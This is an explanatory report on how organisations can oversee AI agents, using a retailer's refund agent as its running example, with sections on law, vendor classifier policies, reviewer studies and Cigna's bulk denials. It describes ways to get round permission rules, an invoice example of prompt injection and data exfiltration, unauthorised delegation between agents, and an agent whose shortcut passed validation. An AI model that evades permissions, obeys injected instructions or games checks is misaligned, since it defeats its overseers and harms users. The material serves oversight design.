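*Article 26*, published by the European Commission, requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

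A supervising agent alone would not satisfy these articles, because both assign oversight to "natural persons", meaning human beings. It could help those people, for example by flagging rejected applicants whose qualifications match the job. Article 14 allows the oversight measures to vary with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Approval without reading is harder to judge, because neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, so an unread approval would plainly fall short. This requirement may not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

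For other high-risk systems, the two articles mainly require companies to make oversight possible. A recruiter might approve every rejection without reading it, even though the provider designed the system properly and her employer gave her training and the power to overrule it. This would defeat the purpose of Article 14, which is to prevent or minimise harm, but it would not prove that either company had broken the law. If her employer allowed her only ten seconds per applicant, however, it could hardly claim to have given her the necessary support. The retailer should therefore check the reviewer's workload as well as her job title before relying on her for compliance.

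### Liability when no one has to approve

Most of the retailer's actions fall outside these rules, so no person has to approve them. The retailer may still have to pay for its agent's mistakes, as Air Canada did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page where the airline said it would not consider claims after a trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days. The airline refused to pay, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

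Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

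The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another and should not have to check one against the other. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

A small-claims ruling like this carries little weight as a precedent. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written evidence without an oral hearing. Air Canada also argued poorly, giving no reason why it should not be liable for its representatives and relying on contract terms that it never produced. The lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), regards the decision as an incremental development because earlier law already dealt with liability for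 pre-programmed tools. The case also concerned wrong advice rather than an action such as a misdirected payment.

The ruling does not require a human approver. The retailer could use a supervising agent alone, and evidence that the agent caught most errors might help to show reasonable care. But if the agent let a misleading message through, the retailer could not defend itself by blaming the agent. Approval from a person who had not read the message would not be a defence either, and might even count as evidence of carelessness.

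### Official guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published more specific advice. It launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026, issued version 1.5 in May and updated it again in June. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance rather than law, and it accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale.

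IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, which can include high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour by the agent and irreversible actions such as making payments and sending communications. If the retailer required approval for every payment and communication, it would bring back much of the reviewing that it cannot afford. IMDA also describes an arrangement in which people approve only payments above a set amount, which would suit refunds better.

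One of the framework's case studies shows how much approval a company may drop. Dayos, a software company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT support requests. The agent resolves about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer's approval, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

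IMDA's framework presents agents that monitor other agents as a complement to human oversight, so a supervising agent alone would not be enough at a checkpoint. A human reviewer would also have to read what they approve. IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections or changes, or very fast responses, may indicate rubber-stamping. It also suggests blocking an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable.

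The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which is not binding either, leaves more room for delegation. Its Principle 10 allows AI-assisted oversight and lets organisations relax approvals after a system has proved reliable. A supervising agent could therefore take over some approvals in time, but only with evidence that it is reliable. Approvals given without reading the requests could not supply that evidence, because the reviewer would not notice the agent's mistakes.

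### A voluntary pledge by AI companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments concern how the signatories govern themselves, so they don't cover the retailer's choice to leave refunds to a supervising agent, or to a team leader who approves them unread.

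## Write down what is acceptable, and revise it

The law leaves most of the retailer's everyday decisions to the retailer, so a supervising agent needs the retailer's own norms in a form it can apply. A written policy can settle the common cases. It won't cover every case, for the same reasons that contracts have gaps, but the retailer can revise it as new cases turn up.

### The structure of a policy for a supervising agent

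Claude Code's auto mode is one of the best-documented examples. Its supervising agent is a language model that Anthropic calls a classifier. A fixed part of the classifier's instructions, the same for every customer, covers how to interpret actions. The classifier must judge an action by what it would do, however harmless the command looks. If a working agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the classifier must assess the script. It must also treat several commands chained together as one action.

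Customers can then fill three slots:

- the *trusted environment*, meaning the code repositories, storage and services that count as inside the organisation
- the *blocked categories*, such as deleting stored data in bulk
- the *exceptions*, which are harmless actions that a block rule would otherwise catch, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement.

In its current documentation, Anthropic divides the blocked categories into *soft blocks*, which an exception or a user's explicit request can override, and *hard blocks*, which neither can override. Customers write the entries in ordinary prose, and Anthropic advises them to write as if they were describing their systems to a new engineer.

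Claude Code is a programming tool, but the retailer could use the same structure for refunds. A first draft might look like this:

| Slot | Retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| Trusted environment | The order database, the payment system and the card that paid for the order |
| Hard block | Any refund to an account that did not pay for the order |
| Soft block | Any refund for a return after day 30 |
| Exceptions | Damaged goods at any time; loyal customers who are slightly late |

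Codex Auto-review accepts a block of text instead of separate lists. The sample in OpenAI's *Managed configuration* has two headings. Under "Environment Profile", the business names the destinations it trusts. Under "Tenant Risk Taxonomy and Allow/Deny Rules", it tells the reviewer to treat uploads to unapproved file-sharing services as high risk, and to deny actions that expose credentials or private code to untrusted destinations. A business can replace this text but not the template around it.

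The reviewer's decision depends on the risk grade. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer denies critical-risk actions. It allows high-risk actions only if the user has given enough authorisation and no deny rule matches, and it can allow low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy permits them. A Codex customer can therefore change many decisions by changing how the reviewer grades a risk, while a Claude Code customer lists what to block and how firmly.

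The two products also differ in who can overrule the organisation. In Codex, an administrator's policy takes precedence over an individual user's. In Claude Code, a developer can't remove the organisation's entries but can add an exception that overrides one of its soft blocks. An organisation that leaves an important norm as a soft block keeps formal authority over it but gives much of the real authority to its developers.

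### Norms the vendor has already chosen

Both products come with a complete default policy. Anthropic expects most organisations to fill in only the trusted environment, so most customers will probably adopt its block rules as their norms. Anthropic started with just over twenty rules, which block four kinds of action: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or disrupting other people's work.

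Anthropic publishes the current list in its guide to permission modes. It is longer and includes choices that sensible businesses might make differently. For example, by default an agent may not merge a code change that no human has approved, or turn a feature of a live product on or off.

Anthropic has also reversed at least one of these norms. When it introduced auto mode, it blocked agents from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, the shared version of the code that everyone builds on, because this could skip review. The current defaults allow it unless another rule or the repository's own protection prevents it. Both choices are defensible, since a small team may do this routinely and a bank probably shouldn't. But customers who kept the defaults had their policy reversed without having chosen either version.

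If a business writes its own list and leaves out the placeholder for the built-in rules, its list replaces all of those rules, and the business no longer receives Anthropic's updates to them. OpenAI similarly advises customers to copy the whole default policy before changing any of it.

*Risk & Policy*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), defines a policy as a set of rules based on an organisation's risk appetite, the level of risk it will accept to meet its objectives. A vendor choosing default settings has to guess that level for all its customers at once. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive at Basware, which sells invoice-processing software, argues that too many organisations have relied on default settings to determine what their agents can access. The executive gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because the defaults are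 long and technical.

### What counts as consent

An explicit user request overrides a soft block, so the classifier has to determine what the user has requested. Auto mode treats whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

In one of Anthropic's examples, adapted from its log of real incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block this command because the deletion was irreversible and the request was vague. The user had not specified which branches to delete, and may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

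To clear a block, a user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, saying "You can force-push" (overwrite a branch's shared history) doesn't clear the block unless the user also names the branch. The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval.

The classifier applies restrictions more broadly than approvals. If a user writes "don't push" or "wait until I review", it blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the condition has been met. However, the classifier finds these restrictions by rereading the conversation each time, so it can lose one when the software condenses a long conversation. Lasting rules therefore belong in the written policy.

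Codex's reviewer also approves nominally risky actions if the user explicitly asked for them (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined also involved consent. The classifier identified the danger but treated the user's words as approval for an action they did not authorise. In one case, it accepted "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push. In others, the user had only approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

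The person who types instructions into Claude Code is usually a developer with some authority over the project, but the person who writes to the retailer's customer-service agent is a customer. "Please refund my brother's card instead" is explicit and specific, yet the customer has no right to authorise it. The retailer's policy therefore also has to state whose consent counts for what. For example, a customer can agree to take a replacement instead of a refund, but only a team leader can approve a refund outside the rules.

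### Instructions from one agent to another

Consent is harder to trace when agents give each other work. In Claude Code, a main agent can start a *subagent* and give it part of a task. The main agent's instruction appears where a user's message would usually be, so a classifier that checked only the subagent would treat the task as fully authorised.

Suppose a manager asks a planning agent to "clear the complaints backlog", and it tells a refund agent to refund all 400 customers in full. The second instruction specifies the action and its scope, so it would pass as consent, but no person gave it.

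Anthropic handles this with checks at three points. Before the subagent starts, the classifier checks the task while it is still clear that an agent chose it. It then reviews the subagent's actions under the usual rules. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work again, because the subagent may have read a web page or file containing hostile instructions. This last check is weaker than the first because the main agent still receives a suspicious report, with a warning attached.

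The retailer could add a general rule that an agent can't pass on more authority than a person gave it. To enforce this, its software would have to attach the manager's original words and limits to the task at every handover. It would also have to record who sent each message, because the text alone doesn't show whether "refund them all" came from a manager or another agent.

### Prose, permissions and formal specifications

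Rules written in prose suit norms that need judgement, such as whether a crushed box makes a kettle "damaged goods", but a model may apply the same words differently in similar cases. Trębacz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, with Auto-review being more expressive but less predictable than traditional security systems.

A *hard permission* in a business system is much more predictable. The Basware executive gives the example of an agent that can read a supplier's record but can't change the bank details, because the finance system blocks the change. The retailer's £500 refund limit works the same way, however persuasive the customer's message is.

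Hard permissions have gaps too, because they cover only the actions that match them. In Claude Code, a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with "git push" does not apply to the same command if an option comes between the two words. An agent could get round the £500 limit with two refunds of £300, unless the limit applies to the whole order. People also write permissions that are far too broad. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users allowed every command that began with "python", which lets an agent run Python code that can do almost anything.

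A third option is to write the norm as a formula and have a solver, a program that reasons by strict logic, check each case against it. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, propose a system that works in four steps:

1. A language model breaks an instruction down into small factual questions.
2. Ordinary code reads some answers, such as prices and dates, directly from the agent's records, and the language model supplies the rest.
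3. The system writes the requirements in Dafny, a programming language designed for proving that software is correct.
4. A solver called Z3 determines whether the facts satisfy every requirement.

In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that if she flies, the hotel must start on the day she arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The solver checks two requirements:

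$$450 + 300 \le 800$$

$$\text{flying} \Rightarrow \text{check-in} \ge \text{arrival}$$

The first condition holds, but the second fails because 15 March is earlier than 16 March. The system therefore rejects the booking. A language model that judged the whole trip at once might miss the one-day mismatch.

However, the second formula is looser than the user's instruction. She wanted the hotel booking to start on the day she arrived, but the formula also allows any later day. A booking from 20 March would pass and leave her without a room for four nights. The solver can prove that a booking satisfies the formula, but not that the formula matches what she meant.

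Zhou and colleagues tested the formal method on records from seven AI models working as agents, and compared it with a language model that judged the same records directly. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. On a benchmark of agents that fabricate results, the formal method raised accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points, to between 90% and 97%. On VitaBench, which covers food delivery, shops and travel and is the closest match to the retailer's work, it raised accuracy by an average of 9 points, to between 64% and 82%. Having the model write ordinary Python checks, without a solver, achieved about 4 of those 9 points.

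A further experiment suggests that the method can make up for a weak judge. A small model with 7 billion parameters detected deception by a model about ten times its size with over 90% accuracy.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with a majority vote of three AI models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5 itself. No person set the standard, so the results don't show that the method would apply a business's norms as its managers intend. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes misinterprets the instruction or extracts the wrong facts. They accept that formal verification alone can't solve this.

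The retailer will probably need a mixture of methods. Cisco's *Policies*, the documentation for a security product, describes one that uses code for the organisation's own rules, pattern matching for obvious problems, and a language model for the unusual cases that remain. The payment system can enforce limits on refund amounts, dates and accounts. A solver might be worth the effort if vouchers, bundles and part-refunds interact in complicated ways. The meaning of "damaged" has to stay in prose, because even a formula would need someone or something to decide whether the kettle was damaged.

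### Test the rule on two managers

Before the retailer tests a supervising agent on its refund rule, it should find out whether people agree on what the rule means. Suppose the draft reads "Accept a late return from a loyal customer if the delay is short." The head of customer service and the finance manager separately judge the same 100 borderline returns:

| | Finance allows | Finance refuses | Total |
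|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service allows | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Customer service refuses | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 70 cases, so their *raw agreement* is 70%. Some of this would happen by chance, even if neither had read the rule. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Customer service allows 60% of the returns and finance allows 50%, so by chance they would both allow 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% and both refuse 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. So $p_e$ is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With only 100 cases the estimate is rough, and the true value could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6.

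Borderline cases are essential for this test. If two managers each approved 99% of ordinary refunds at random, they would agree about 98% of the time, with a kappa of about zero.

Suppose a supervising agent decides all 100 returns exactly as the head of customer service would. It makes no errors by her standard, but by the finance manager's, it lets through 20 of the 50 returns he would refuse (a 40% miss rate) and blocks 10 of the 50 he would allow (a 20% false-alarm rate).

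A better model can't fix this, because any decision in each of the 30 disputed cases is wrong by one manager's standard. An agent's average accuracy across the two managers therefore can't exceed 85%. If a vendor claims that its agent judges late returns with 95% accuracy, the retailer should ask whose judgement the vendor measured it against.

The managers should discuss the 30 disputed cases. They might discover that one of them counts anyone with an old account as loyal and considers ten days a "short" delay, while the other looks at recent purchases and considers only three days short. Someone with authority over both departments then has to decide which definitions to use. The new rule might read, "Accept a return up to five days late from a customer who has bought something in each of the last three years, unless the customer has already returned two items late this year."

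The managers then judge 100 new cases, since they may remember their answers to the old ones. If they both allow 50, both refuse 42, and each allow 4 that the other refuses, raw agreement is 92% and kappa is about 0.84, although high agreement doesn't make the rule good. The retailer can now score an agent on the 92 agreed cases and send cases like the other 8 to a person.

### Exceptions, and when they become the rule

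An *exception* lets one case through and leaves the rule unchanged. In Codex, for example, a user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but not of similar ones. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't allow users to overrule that kind of denial. The retailer could likewise let a team leader accept a single late return worth up to £100, provided she records her reason, but let nobody in customer service approve a refund to a stranger's account.

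Some approvals fall between a one-time exception and a standing rule. For example, Codex users can approve a type of action for the rest of a session, according to OpenAI's account of how it runs Codex. This saves time, but the user approves later actions without seeing them.

Exceptions can also change a norm without anyone deciding to. Suppose team leaders accept 19 of the next 20 returns that arrive six to ten days late. Staff soon expect approval, customers tell their friends, and the limit for loyal customers is now ten days late in practice, although the written limit is still five.

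Vendors make it easy to turn such habits into rules. Anthropic recommends adding an exception when the classifier repeatedly blocks a routine action. If a user hasn't described any trusted systems and auto mode has blocked several actions, Claude Code offers to draft entries from the project's files and commands in recent sessions. The user must accept or reject the whole draft before editing it. This is a convenient way to find out what people do, but past commands show what an agent was able to do, which may not be what the organisation wants.

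When a safe, routine action keeps needing review, OpenAI advises customers to add a narrow permission for it instead of teaching the reviewer to approve repeated requests. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend adding one such rule at a time, and only when you can explain why skipping the approval is safe.

The retailer could set a trigger, such as five exceptions for the same reason in a month. Someone would then have to adopt the exception as a rule, stop granting it, or let a named person decide each case. The number is arbitrary, but a fixed trigger forces a decision before granting the exception becomes a habit.

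The team leader who grants the exceptions should not sign the new rule, because a looser rule makes her own work easier. The person who settled the managers' dispute should sign it. The Basware executive observes that most deployment plans describe how an agent gains authority, but very few describe how it loses it. Tightening a rule can be quicker than loosening one. The retailer could let any team leader suspend an exception immediately, since a wrongly blocked refund usually causes only a delay.

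Vendor updates also need human sign-off. Claude Code can print its current default rules, so a business that uses it can compare them with the version it last approved and treat each difference as a proposed change to the business's norms.

Even a small change of wording can affect cases nobody had in mind. Before anyone signs, the retailer should apply the old and new versions of the policy to the same few hundred past refunds and list the decisions that change. The signer can review a list of 20 changed decisions much more reliably than she can predict the effects of a new sentence.

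## Make a person's sign-off a real decision

Sign-off protects the retailer only if the person who signs has judged the refund or rule she is approving. When Anthropic tested this on more than a thousand people, most approved a dangerous action.

### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a controlled study that compared people with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request never ran anything dangerous.

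The testers blocked the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
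| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person who serves as a second check needs to catch commands that the classifier misses. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, though with so few catches the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. They caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Instead, the testers and the classifier had *correlated misses*, meaning that they tended to let through the same unacceptable actions, probably because some dangerous commands look harmless to any reviewer. Together, they blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 6 more than the classifier blocked alone.

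The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and some of those who reached 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start. Tiredness can't be the main explanation for the misses, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

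The study has serious limits. Anthropic sells the classifier and used the results to justify making auto mode the default on several plans. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, although the data come only from Claude Code. The task was artificial, the testers weren't protecting their own systems, and they lost nothing if they approved the wrong command. A developer guarding her company's database would surely look harder. The study measured only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either reviewer would have blocked a harmless one. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 1,053 sessions are much weaker evidence than they appear to be.

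Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 in which users were working on their own projects. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This points the same way, but the evidence is weaker because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

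If the retailer's reviewers did no better than the testers, 83 hours of review a day would catch one or two of its ten unacceptable actions.

### Better results in independent experiments

People have done much better in some other tests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some left those decisions to a model, and the rest set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

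The participants who set rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action (about 60%) and 14.5 points less than the model (about 54%). The gap between people who approved each action and the model could easily be chance, so people were not clearly worse than an AI reviewer here.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests. Those who saw a conventional approval prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

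The reviewer's situation may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's 13.6%. In both independent experiments, reviewing was the participant's whole job, there were fewer than 20 decisions, and between 39% and 50% of the actions were unacceptable. Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command among many ordinary ones while they were coding. The retailer's reviewers would only have to review, but just one action in a thousand would be unacceptable, so they would probably be less alert than Yan's participants.

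### What approval rates can show

The 97% approval rate for permission requests in Claude Code does not prove that users are careless, since even a perfect reviewer at the retailer would approve 99.9% of actions. The study with testers is better evidence of carelessness because Anthropic knew that the right answer was to refuse.

The 97% figure also excludes requests that users have chosen not to be shown. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

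Another explanation is that approval requests don't give people enough information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems that agents caused with users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request was uninformative. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which the request doesn't show. Reports of problems can't show how often review works, but they suggest that some approvals that look like laziness result from poorly presented requests.

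Users reject 39% of plans, which may mean that people judge better at the level of plans. A plan usually arrives once, in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants, which she knows well. The retailer's team leader can quickly see that a full refund for all 400 customers is too generous, but she would find it much harder to notice that one of the 400 payments is going to the wrong account.

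But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found a mistake, and a plan is easy to change before the work starts. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were faulty, or how many faulty plans users approved. To find out, it would have to put faults into plans as it did with commands. A sound plan can also lead to bad actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

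Having people set rules in advance doesn't automatically help either. It lets them decide at a calmer moment only if the rules settle whether an action can go ahead. Yan's participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This sent most decisions back to them during the day, when they often said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, a person approved 133, and only 15 went through under an "allow" rule.

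### Why attention fails

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening. She is then less prepared to step in when the machine fails, even though she is there to do that. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents create the same problem. A team leader who used to issue refunds herself may forget how to trace a payment after two years of approving an agent's refunds, and a new colleague may never have learned.

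Automation bias, the over-reliance that the EU AI Act warns about, makes the problem worse. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own view, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Both can affect even the first approval of the day, while approval fatigue builds up as requests accumulate. Fatigue could explain the testers' decline from 17% to 5%, but automation bias or a lack of stakes or knowledge would better explain why fresh testers missed so much.

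Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiment, but the general pattern is much older than AI agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises earlier research on permission prompts, which found that showing people a request does not ensure that they understand it, and that they pay less attention to repeated warnings.

It is harder to establish whether people also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers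 weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they admit they had no direct measure of the code's quality. The companies behind all four of the main agents also updated them during the period. Better code could explain the fall in comments, because reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed. The results therefore fit reviewers growing careless and agents improving about equally well.

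Careless approval could also affect how future agents behave. Mitchell and colleagues worry that developers will train agents on signals such as user approval. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents that write that way. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to treat a high approval rate as proof that an agent is good.

### Careful people who still miss the fault

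Reviewers can also work hard and miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but when their oversight failed, they had not produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, or sometimes had misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. The retailer therefore learns very little by asking a reviewer whether she is sure.

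*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an example from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One task used video of fruit flies moving while a small light turned on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average speed for each fly and then average across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

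The retailer's agent could make the same kind of mistake. It might correctly refund a broken kettle because the customer's message was angry, without using the photograph of the damage. A reviewer who checked only the refund would approve it, and the agent would then refund the next angry customer whose kettle was fine.

In another task, the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A walking fly's left and right legs should alternate, so the lead researcher plotted their movement to see quickly whether something had gone badly wrong. The plot would miss a subtler error that sometimes occurred when the agent moved data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. This error shifted every label by one video frame, but the code ran without errors and the plot still looked plausible. A good check can be simple, but someone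 who knows the work has to choose it, and it catches only some errors.

Passi and Singh conclude that a person can intervene usefully only if she knows what the agent can and can't do, can observe what it is doing, and can control it. They think vendors tend to provide controls such as a pause button but neglect the knowledge and observation a person needs to decide when to use them. Full records don't solve this, because they can be too long to follow. In one system they cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Their fieldwork covers researchers who were deliberately looking for faults, so it shows what kinds of fault people can miss but not how often ordinary users miss them.

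### Cigna's bulk denials

The American health insurer Cigna is a disputed example of sign-off in name only. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compared each claim with a list of the conditions for which Cigna considered a test or treatment acceptable, and sent claims that didn't match to a company doctor for denial.

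Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Cigna gave its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled.

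Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. The denial letter carried a Cigna doctor's signature and described the test as not "medically necessary". When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so most mistaken denials would never have been discovered.

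Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that it cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that having doctors review each one manually would add expense.

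Muney's defence has some force. If the list was sound, the important decision was approving the list, and reading each file would have added little. But then the doctor's signature on each letter added only the appearance that a doctor had considered the case. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna couldn't simply replace that review with a well-made rule.

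Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge let some claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go forward, given Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. He dismissed others. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three of the patients lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

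In August 2026, both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They had exchanged most of their documents and were still questioning witnesses. Two named plaintiffs remained, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut. The parties proposed to argue from October 2026 to March 2027 about whether the California case could proceed as a class action. The court had not yet decided whether Cigna's process was unlawful.

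PxDx matched claims against a list and was much simpler than an AI agent. But the retailer could easily build the same arrangement by giving a team leader a screen of 50 proposed refusals, one button and a monthly target.

### Show the reviewer the consequence

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if those reviews are much more careful than the ones in Anthropic's own study. Changing what the reviewer sees is one of the few remedies researchers have tested on agents' actions.

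In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request seems fine because the recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, but it is unacceptable only because the agent earlier copied the raw data into the file.

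The 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues divided them into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different screen:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
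| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

According to the consequence statement for the invoices, the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether this broke the user's instructions.

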